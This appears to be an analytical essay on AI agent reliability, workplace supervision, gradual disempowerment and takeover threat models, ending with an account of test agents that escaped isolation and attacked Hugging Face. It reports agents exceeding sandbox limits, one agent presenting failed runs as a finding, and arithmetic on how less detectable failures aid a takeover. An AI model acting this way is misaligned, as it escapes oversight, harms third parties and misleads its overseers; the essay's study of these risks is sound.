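| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 1 hour 16 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |

An agent that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two days is dependable only for tasks that take a person a few minutes.

The measurements depart from Ord's model in several ways. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, which is closer to the right-hand column if the preview's 50% horizon was near the sixteen hours Marcus cited. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 15 minutes, Ord's model predicts that success would fall from 91% on two-minute tasks to 25% on 30-minute ones, but Nguyen and Fithian found little difference in difficulty over that range.

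Ord's model also fits poorly with the results of repeated attempts. If random slips caused the failures, an agent would succeed four times in a row on only about 6% of tasks at its 50% horizon, but METR's results are far more consistent. Many failures must therefore come from something the agent cannot do or has misunderstood, and extra care at each step would not fix them. The model is still a useful rule of thumb for how much shorter tasks must be when the required success rate is higher.

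Neither curve is well tested at 99%. METR's suite is too small to include many tasks of any particular length. A benchmark would also need an almost perfect answer key, because if 2% of the answers were wrong, even a flawless agent would appear to fail 2% of the time.

### Will reliability catch up?

Both curves in the table imply that reliability follows capability after a delay. In Ord's model, an agent that completes a task half the time needs a time horizon about 69 times as long to complete it 99% of the time. That takes about six doublings, or two years at the recent rate of one every four months. With METR's type of curve, the delay is about two and a half years. These estimates depend on the trend continuing and on the curves being right at 99%, where there is the least data.

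Witkin, however, tentatively forecasts in Arachne that reliability will keep lagging behind capability. He relies on the Princeton study and ten other benchmarks, and notes that no model comes close to 90% on any of the ten. He also compares progress on two of them, the banking version of τ-bench and a test of factual accuracy called FACTS, with progress on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. Within most model families, scores on the index rose faster.

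Most of this evidence measures accuracy on difficult tasks, not reliability. A model that fails 63% of banking tasks may be unable to do many of them. As Witkin presents them, only three of the ten benchmarks report how often a model succeeds on every attempt at a task, and one of those is TaxBench, whose figures appear to be calculated rather than measured. The banking test is also part of the index he compares it with. The Princeton results support him better because they separate reliability from accuracy, but they also show real improvement in calibration and safety.

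A reader who commented on Witkin's essay suspected that the solution to unreliable AI is more AI. People are unreliable too, and software companies use testing and review to remove enough errors to make the product acceptable. Different models could write the specification, the code and the tests, and review each other's work, while sharing little information. They might be less careful than the best people but repeat the process much faster.

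The arithmetic of error correction supports this idea, provided the checker doesn't make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong, and 30% of those errors come from a false belief that the checker shares. The checker catches none of the errors caused by that belief and 90% of the others. The chance of completing 100 steps without an uncorrected error is then 69%, compared with 90% in the earlier example. Adding more checkers with the same false belief could not raise that chance above 74%.

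Rabanser and colleagues give two reasons to expect this problem. AI models often share training data and fail in similar ways, so a vote among them is less informative than a vote among independent judges. And when one agent uses another's output, an invented fact can become the basis for all the later work. The three chatbots that misled Rivet's client show that models can agree with each other and still be wrong.

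A checker that works in a different way avoids much of this. A program that verifies a mathematical proof doesn't depend on the model's false beliefs, and neither does a bank statement that shows whether a payment arrived. But such checks cover only what somebody designed them to cover. On SusVibes, a coding benchmark that Witkin cites, the best agent wrote working code for 73% of tasks but secure code for only 29%, so testing whether the code worked would have missed many dangerous flaws.

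Reliability will therefore probably improve fastest where capability already has, in mathematics and the parts of software that a program can test. Witkin's forecast is more plausible for work such as tax advice or corporate strategy, where another language model would often check the results. Even there, the HiL-Bench result suggests that developers can train agents in some of the habits they lack, such as asking for help.

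Cost is probably a smaller obstacle than shared mistakes, although the reader who proposed more AI worried that enough checking could double the cost of employing a programmer. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) puts the cost of an AA-Briefcase task at $17.79 with that model's most expensive setting. Having a second agent redo the task would bring this to about $36, which is little to pay for a financial model or a board presentation if the second agent can find the first one's mistakes.

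## Does unreliability prevent a takeover?

An agent that rarely finishes an office project without a mistake seems unlikely to seize power over a country. Witkin draws this conclusion in Arachne, and Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, develops it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every route to a takeover requires AI agents to succeed at long, high-stakes efforts.
2. Today's agents usually fail at such efforts.
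3. Their reliability is improving slowly.
4. A takeover is therefore unlikely for now.

Witkin spends nearly all of his essay on the evidence that agents are unreliable and on his less certain forecast that they will stay that way. He gives one sentence to the premise that a takeover would require "thousands, or even millions of high-precision, high-stakes executions". Skorburg relies on the same evidence but also considers what particular takeovers would require.

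Skorburg discusses four routes to a takeover. In "Capture", AI systems become indispensable to officials and keep up effective strategies despite setbacks and opposition. In "the Underground", an AI runs a criminal enterprise for months or years without being caught. "The Turn" requires a long period of good behaviour, followed by robots that don't need human supply chains. "The Cold War" requires an AI to compromise every computer on Earth at once. He argues that all four require AI systems "reliable enough to pull it off".

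Any plan can fail if the agents carrying it out are too unreliable, so we can't tell whether unreliability would prevent a takeover without knowing how reliable the agents would need to be. A criminal enterprise can survive losing some of its bank accounts, but an attack that has to reach every computer at once has almost no room for error. However, an AI might get what it wanted from far fewer computers.

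Witkin's version also assumes that office work is a good test of the skills a takeover needs. An earlier essay, *The bullseye framework*, similarly predicted that most artificial general intelligence would be "fallible and beatable". A commenter on the essay replied that companies will want AI that is good at strategic planning, cybersecurity, running large organisations and getting people to do what it wants. The commenter thought the skills for running a multinational company overlap considerably with those for taking control of people. If so, Witkin is right to treat failure at office work as evidence about takeover, but companies that pay to make agents dependable managers will also improve the skills a takeover needs.

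### Retrying until something works

A takeover need not be one unbroken chain of correct steps. Many copies of a model can run at once, divide the work, correct each other and try again when something fails. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose an agent has a 1% chance of breaking into a certain network each time it tries. If it makes 700 independent attempts, its chance of getting in at least once is:

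1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%

Now suppose that each failure also carries a 5% chance that somebody notices and puts an end to the whole effort. On any attempt, the agent has a 1% chance of getting in and a 4.95% chance (0.99 × 0.05) of failing and being stopped. Otherwise it tries again. Its overall chance of getting in is therefore:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495) ≈ 17%

The number of attempts available hardly matters now, because the effort lasts only about 17 attempts on average. The table shows how the result changes with the agent's ability and the risk of detection.

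| Chance that a failure ends the effort | Agent succeeds on 1% of attempts | Agent succeeds on 10% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 96% |
| 5% | 17% | 69% |
| 50% | 2% | 18% |

In this example, making the agent's failures ten times harder to notice helps it almost as much as making it ten times as good at the task.

Retrying helps only where failure has little consequence or goes unnoticed. A program that guesses passwords against a stolen file on its own computer can fail billions of times without anyone knowing, but an agent that asks a general to join a coup may get only one attempt. The consequences of failure matter much more in a long campaign. If a campaign has five steps like the break-in and failure has no consequences, the agent has a better than 99% chance of completing them all. If each failed attempt carries the 5% risk of detection, the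 chance is about 1 in 7,500.

These figures assume that the attempts come one after another and that detecting one stops the rest. If 700 copies struck in the same minute, about seven would get in before anyone could react, although around 35 of the failures would raise an alarm. Defenders who caught one copy might also miss the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that blocking an essential step makes one route to catastrophe less likely but may leave others open.

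### Mistakes that every copy shares

Making 700 attempts helps this much only if the attempts are independent, and attempts by copies of one model usually are not. Suppose that nine times out of ten, all the copies share a false belief about the network that makes every attempt fail. Otherwise, each attempt has a 10% chance of success. A single attempt still succeeds 1% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 700 succeeds falls from 99.9% to 10%. Real agents are closer to this example, since they mostly fail on the same tasks each time. They could do better by learning from a failure or by working with different models.

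Shared mistakes also weaken the defence. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that if essential institutions depend on the same models, their failures may be correlated.

Conflict also tolerates different mistakes from office work. Skorburg calls an accountant who gets only 80% of a tax return right "worse than worthless", but a burglar who can open only one door in five may still get into a house. In a conflict, it is enough to do better than the opponent, and an army can lose several battles and still win the war. However, an office worker's colleagues usually help fix a mistake, whereas people who discovered an attempted takeover would use the agent's mistakes against it. An agent that gained power would then have to keep it while people tried to remove the agent. Unreliability therefore protects much better against a long political campaign than against a series of break-ins.

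Unreliability may also affect whether an agent attempts a takeover at all. According to *a framework for thinking about ai power seeking*, classic arguments about AI risk assume systems so powerful that they could take over very easily, in many different ways. Without that assumption, the choice is more complicated, because an AI could lose whatever it already has if its attempt fails. It may do better to wait. But an overconfident agent might make a hopeless attempt and do great damage before people stopped it, though the attempt would at least warn them.

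### When unreliability makes agents more dangerous

People who argue that unreliability will prevent a takeover count every kind of failure as reassuring. Witkin, for example, cites a finding by Rabanser and colleagues that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 committed safety violations of medium or high severity on 6% and 12% of tasks respectively, including unauthorised actions and failures to protect personal data. Failures like these are a good reason not to give an agent a job, but they shouldn't make us less worried about losing control of it.

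Unreliable ability makes a takeover harder, whereas unreliable obedience means people have to stop the agent more often. An agent that tries to pay a supplier but sends the money to the wrong account has unreliable ability. If it makes the payment after its owner told it not to, its obedience is unreliable. The 6% and 12% figures mix the two, since an agent can also break a rule through incompetence.

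Agents that usually obey a safety rule will probably still break it at some point if it comes up often enough. If they obey it 99% of the time and it comes up 700 times, the chance of at least one violation is 99.9%. Whether a violation matters depends on what the agent can do. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were disobedient and also capable enough to break in.

Inconsistent behaviour would make a conspiracy harder, however. If 100 copies of a model took part in a secret plan and each had a 1% chance of telling somebody, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. Unreliable agents are therefore more likely to cause scattered incidents than an organised takeover. Skorburg similarly thinks a catastrophe that people could recover from is likely, for example through AI-assisted cyberattacks or unreliable agents in weapons and infrastructure, but he doesn't worry much about a sudden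 takeover.

He adds that this protection holds only "for now, anyway". Some people expect it to fail soon, at least for hacking. According to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that AI could take over the entire internet in 6–12 months. If that happened, agents would have become dangerous hackers well before dependable office workers. This is plausible because hacking gives fast feedback and failed attempts can often be repeated easily. Controlling computers would still give AI less power than controlling a country. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress or kill others, which reliable agents would make easier.

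### Losing power without a takeover

Reliability matters much less if AI systems don't have to defeat anyone. People could instead become dependent on them by handing over decisions they cannot later take back, and that dependence could be as permanent as a takeover. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* traces the idea to Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*, which described humanity "going out with a whimper".

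*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligent AI, that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where greenhouse gas emissions that seem minor individually add up to a significant total.

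Her main example is a fictional scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has ruined public debate, criminals break into homes through smart devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, and people who no longer trust the news or their governments riot. Small errors in AI systems become serious under the strain and spread to hospitals and communication networks, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

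No AI rules the world at the end of this scenario, and the systems' unreliability makes the collapse worse. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. Her example is COVID-19, a local outbreak that disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks can spread but weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because most economies recovered.

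Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of human power that could look like prosperity. They argue that economies and governments serve people because people deliberately influence them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they need people's work. That need gives companies and governments a reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content. About 60% of American GDP has long gone to pay for labour, and workers spend much of that money as consumers. If AI did the work instead, people would lose wages, influence as consumers and the ability to strike.

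Governments would need their citizens less too. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded mainly by oil, which can often ignore their citizens because they don't depend on their taxes. Even a dictator has so far needed human police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), military leaders will inevitably conclude that faster and potentially cheaper AI systems should replace human operators. A perfectly obedient AI army would be dangerous because it would remove one of the last limits on whoever commanded it.

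Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy and have little influence over their governments. In the absolute form, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution may not be able to correct a failing one. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, they say citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. A failing institution can also influence the ones that might correct it, as when the tobacco industry used its money to shape government policy and public attitudes.

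### Would everyone lose power?

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper, argues that the most convincing versions of the theory either rely on misaligned AI or leave a few people with enormous power. If people stop earning wages, income will go to the owners of capital, who are also people. This could still produce extreme inequality, because most people own little capital. If AI systems earn money themselves, governments can tax it.

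Another objection in the notes is that it is unclear how the presidents of leading countries and the heads of AI companies would lose power. If their AI systems were aligned, these few dozen people could get truthful warnings about what was coming and agree to prevent it. The notes include a guess that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. This is a strong objection to the claim that all humans would lose control, but everyone outside those few dozen people could still lose it.

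One version described in the notes is harder to dismiss. In it, about twenty AI companies and several blocs of countries compete, and their systems are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, so no AI has to deceive an unwilling public. The people who insist on truthful AI use less of it, start fewer companies and become a shrinking minority.

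Owning capital would protect people only as long as somebody enforced their property rights. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) treats the relationship between people and AI as a bargain, and argues that institutions will protect people only while the AI's loss from doing without them, plus its loss from a conflict, exceeds the share of resources they need. Suppose, with invented figures, that people need 5% of all resources, and that the AI would lose 3% by doing without them and 4% in a conflict. The total loss is 7%, so people are safe. If robots made human help unnecessary, the loss would fall to 4%, and the bargain would no longer protect people. According to the paper, laws could still protect them if they remained binding after people had lost their leverage. Because the calculation assumes an AI that would take what people need whenever it gained by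 doing so, it supports the notes' claim that the danger depends heavily on misalignment.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) gives a more hopeful view of politics, pointing out that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may continue, but expect politicians to rely on AI for advice about which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law says. Voters would then still choose the politicians but have little effect on what the government did.

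Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team describe feedback loops that only make matters worse, and leave out people's resistance to their own decline. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, and farm labourers later attacked threshing machines. Jedlička admits that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived, but he notes that many of the workers now threatened by AI are highly skilled professionals who may be better at organising. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to follow different paths because their institutions differ, which makes a smooth, worldwide decline less likely. Resistance would have to come early, though, since Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-assisted police and surveillance to make effective protest increasingly difficult.

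A slow process would at least give people time to respond, and they could use AI to help. But one contributor to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thinks the current technical plans would not be enough even if they succeeded. In the contributor's example, governments might stir up patriotism to win an AI race with a rival, and it would be harder to control than to stir up.

The last question in the notes is whether handing decisions to AI would be bad at all, since people are often selfish and incompetent and an aligned AI might govern better. It may make better individual decisions, but that is a poor reason to make the handover irreversible, because people would then have no remedy if they had misjudged the AI's aims.

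### Does unreliability speed up the handover?

Skorburg thinks the gap between capability and reliability protects people from decisive risks but adds to accumulative ones. He uses Waymo, which spent more than a decade developing its self-driving taxis, as an example of how to make an AI system reliable. Waymo began in a small part of suburban Phoenix with new roads, a regular street grid and sunny weather. Because the cars were reliable there, Waymo could put them on real roads and collect the data it needed to drive elsewhere. By June 2026 they had covered over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads.

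Skorburg expects that most attempts to make agents reliable will involve rebuilding human work around what AI can do, and this worries him more than a rebellion. A hospital, for example, might convert its records to a format that suits its agent, standardise the decisions the agent handles poorly and stop training clerks to do the agent's work. Each change would make the agent more reliable and the hospital less able to manage without it.

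However, unreliability also slows the handover, because most organisations that use agents still have people supervise them closely. The effect Skorburg fears is therefore probably strongest for agents that are good enough to adopt but occasionally make serious mistakes. Reviewers who find an error in every fifth report will keep checking, but if they find one in only every thousandth, they may stop before the most serious error appears.

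The same can happen when an AI has no power to act. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) concludes that a system that can only talk gains control as its user stops second-guessing it. A test before release might show that no single answer could do much harm, but each answer affects how much the user trusts the next. This weakens the case for limiting AI to giving advice. A finance director who has accepted the model's last 500 recommendations may still have to approve each payment, but the model is effectively deciding.

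People can hand over decisions to AI systems without losing power for good. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may keep the right to overrule the systems, the ability to replace them and institutions that can change the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only if people no longer have a realistic way to regain control. Frequent failures could help preserve one, since a hospital whose agent breaks down every month has to keep staff who can work without it.

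## What does the use of agents at work show?

Most organisations that use AI agents do not let them work alone for long. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams, from start-ups to major technology companies, for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Their main results cover the 86 survey responses about agents that were in use or in a pilot. These agents worked in 26 fields, most often technology, finance and corporate services, and a few had more than a million users a day.

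Of these agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. If a step is roughly one tool call, the online shop's repair agent would have taken fewer than five, but a long session with a coding agent would have taken more than ten. Experts, operators or users checked the output of 74% of the agents. About half used another AI model as a judge, but every interviewed team that did so also had people review the work.

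Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. It completes each part by itself but cannot decide to do something else. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with rigorous automated tests.

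### Why teams keep agents on a short leash

The teams' most common reason was reliability. When asked for their top priority, 38% of practitioners chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. Teams often had no ready-made tests for their agent's work, so experts had to check it. Errors also became more common as tasks grew more complex. A coding agent can check within minutes whether its program runs, but the insurance agent's mistakes might be noticed only when somebody loses money or a patient has to wait.

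Other reasons had more to do with the organisation than the agent. Old software and existing security rules limited what some agents could access. One team had to keep an older model running alongside its replacement because the newer model broke procedures that engineers had built around how the old one behaved.

Many teams also limited what a mistake could affect. One agent that investigates software failures could write a report for an engineer but could not change the live system. Other agents had only the permissions of the employee using them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of control, which does not depend on trusting the agent. The agents were still useful under these limits. Teams whose agents took minutes to respond said they were still ten times as fast as a person.

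The percentages are rough. Only 60 people answered the question about steps and 31 answered the one about checking, so the headline figures represent about 41 and 23 agents. Many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks, and the survey left out projects companies had abandoned. The interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, which are several generations old.

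### What happened when one company doubled its output

More recent evidence from one company shows how quickly human checking can shrink. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the firm from January 2024 to April 2026.

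The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To separate AI's effect from everything else that changed, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after adopting AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22. AI's estimated effect is then:

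(30 / 20) / (22 / 20) ≈ 1.36

On the real data, their main estimate was 1.46 at the level of AI use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, kept rising with use, and had roughly doubled after nine months. The size of the effect is uncertain. The basic model gave an average gain of 42%, but two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and his colleagues think these two methods understate an effect that grows over time.

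The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The extra pull requests also included proportionally more new features and bug fixes. But these figures don't measure how useful the added code was. The company was also close to an ideal case, with many new projects and no limit on AI spending. Its monthly bill for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

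Human reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, and late in the study the company began to let software approve some changes. Even so, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

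The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers reverse only the mistakes they notice, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. An ambitious target and a shortage of reviewers were enough to make the company loosen its supervision without strong evidence that this was safe, even without a deceptive AI or a ruthless competitor.

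### Why more code has not meant as much more software

A much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), tracks what happens to the extra code after it is written. It combined records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with data on their use of AI. The study matched developers who adopted a tool with similar developers who had not, and compared them over time. Autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines, raised the number of saved code changes by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

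The gains shrank at each later stage. According to MIT Sloan, developers using AI started 50% more projects than those who didn't, but made only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps on four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. Total use may understate the benefit, since people have limited time for apps and could be switching to better ones.

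The paper attributes the shrinkage to the human work that remains, such as deciding what to build and whether it is ready. It puts the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, more of one is useless without more of the other. As an illustration, suppose that coding (C) and other human work (H) are equally important to a release. The standard formula with an elasticity of 0.25 is:

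output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If C rises from 1 to 2.8, an increase of 180%, and H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Unlimited coding would raise it by at most 26%. Better coding agents would therefore add almost nothing unless AI also took over some of the other work or people reorganised it.

In both studies, developers had chosen when to adopt AI. METR's 2025 trial avoided this problem by randomizing whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. The developers took about 20% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, although they had expected it to speed them up.

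That result covers tools from early 2025, and METR started a larger trial that August to update it. In February, METR (2026) announced that the new data were unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. Suppose AI makes half of all developers 40% faster and does nothing for the rest. If most of the developers it helps refuse to join, the trial will find almost no benefit. Their refusal suggests that the tools had become more useful, but they may have been mistaken, as developers in the earlier trial were about their own speed.

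### Can an agent do the whole job?

Freelance work is a useful test of agents because it avoids most of the obstacles inside a company. A client sends a description and receives a finished file, so nobody has to reorganise a department or connect the agent to an old database. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, web development and data analysis. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*.

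Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes this as work "a paying client would actually accept". When the index first appeared, the best agent scored 2.5%. Eight months later, in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, or about 39 projects, according to The Decoder. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%.

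The best score had grown more than sixfold, but Fable 5 still fell short on five projects out of six. Many of the projects involve three-dimensional models, video or sound, so the index is a poor guide to agents that work mainly with text and code. Even a high score would not settle the matter, because the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas an employee often has to work out what the task is (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*).

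Epoch AI tried to include more of that difficulty by giving models its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

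They warned that earning 65% of the points did not put the models 65% of the way to automation, because those points may have been the easy ones. Every result would have needed revision or been unacceptable if a human colleague had submitted it. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment or learning a style from examples. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after being given many examples of Epoch's graphics.

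In research, the models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into practical experiments. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Hong tested Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and they did not meet the employee standard either.

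Epoch is one small organisation with its own standards and house style, so the exact scores may not apply elsewhere. But Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work.

### Are the agents or the organisations holding back the gains?

There are two competing explanations for why organisations give agents little autonomy and see only modest gains. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities (2026)* takes the survey results as a sign that models are not yet reliable enough to work alone for longer. If so, agents cannot do much more than organisations already let them do. The other explanation is that agents could do more, but organisations have not yet changed their software, rules and working habits, a delay similar to the slow spread of electricity through factories.

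The software company's records fit both explanations. Output grew as developers gained experience with AI, which suggests that people and procedures were adapting. But three new Claude models came out in the same period, so the growth may have come from better AI instead. He and colleagues tried to separate the two by looking for a jump in output after each release. As a check, they also looked for one after an invented release in August 2025, before any of the real ones. The invented release seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones, so the method could not separate the effect of better models from that of a general rise in AI use.

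Their comparison of old and new code has the same problem. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that could have been due to chance. Agents may find old code harder to understand, or the teams that maintain it may work in ways that suit agents less. The table lists some better tests.

| Test | Expected result if agents cannot do more | Expected result if organisations have not adapted |
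|---|---|---|
| Give a better model to randomly chosen teams and change nothing else | They soon produce more and intervene less | Little changes at first |
| Give the same model to established firms and to new firms designed around agents | Both gain about the same | The new firms gain much more |
| Record how often a human check changes the agent's work | Often | Rarely |

The last test would be the easiest to run, since many companies already have the records. If clinicians correct one insurance request in five, the agent needs their supervision, but if they correct only one in a thousand, the hospital could probably let it do more, unless the rare mistake is disastrous.

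On present evidence, each explanation fits different kinds of work. Epoch wanted to automate its tasks and had few habits to overcome, and most freelance projects involve no reorganisation, so the failures there are mainly due to the agents' own limitations. In programming, where agents are strongest, their use came with 180% more code changes but only 30% more releases, which suggests that the people and procedures around them limit the gains. Even if both problems are solved, some human involvement may remain by choice, and Pan and colleagues think it could endure as a principle of good design.

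Whether AI remains a limited tool depends partly on why companies supervise agents. If they do so only because agents make mistakes, they will supervise less as mistakes become rarer, even when nobody has checked the agents' aims. Limits set by law or professional duty should last longer. Neither required the software company's reviews, which declined within months.

### What workplace data cannot show

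Workplace data lag behind AI development. Pan and colleagues finished collecting theirs in November 2025, and the records of the 802 developers end in April 2026, before Fable 5 existed. Neither dataset can include AI companies' unreleased models, which are the ones a takeover starting inside a company would involve.

Those companies also use agents differently than their customers do, and face few of the usual barriers to adoption. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as "soaring". A hospital's ten-step limit therefore doesn't show how much freedom a research agent has at OpenAI, or how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic.

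Employers also pay for only some of what agents can do. Accounting firms don't ask their agents to copy themselves to another company's servers, hide from monitoring software or persuade a guard to open a door, so an agent could be excellent at any of these without improving productivity figures. Similarly, an agent's failure to produce a good animation is weak evidence that it cannot break into a computer.

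Evidence from agents' use at work is weakest on whether their aims conflict with those of their users. In most office work, doing what the user wants is also the easiest way to score well, so an agent that aims to help customers and one that aims only for high ratings may behave identically for years. Output data can even make misbehaviour look like success. If the freight company's agent falsified delivery times, its recorded performance would improve.

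Tight restrictions make it harder to study whether agents would resist human control, because they remove the opportunities to resist. An agent that stops after five steps and can only write reports has never been able to resist a shutdown or take access it was refused. Its clean record is good evidence that the restrictions work on that agent in that job, but very weak evidence about what it would do without them.

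## What do the 2026 break-ins by AI agents show?

Agents at work rarely get a chance to break out of their restrictions. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test environment had that chance and broke out. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face.

Two reports on the incident came out on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' conduct for METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI's technical report covers a longer period and explains why the company's safeguards failed.

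### How the attack developed

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the test would measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from a shared internal store. The store gave them a way to reach each other and, eventually, the internet.

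| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in the store asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store, and an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 26 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator control of the store |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' message board, but the staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
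| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the store; OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the messages, and restarts its tests |
| 8 July | Agents in the new tests set up another message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed online, and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds more join in |
| 12 July | Many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stop running at the same moment |
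| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and then to connect its agents with the attack |

The agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Once the attack began, over 90% of the agents active on the board joined it. They copied four private collections of Hugging Face's code. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands in one small part of the company's live system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of servers.

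About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public.

### Why the agents did it

The agents were trying to pass the test. Many of its tasks appear impossible, because the flaw an agent has to use cannot lead to the flag. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

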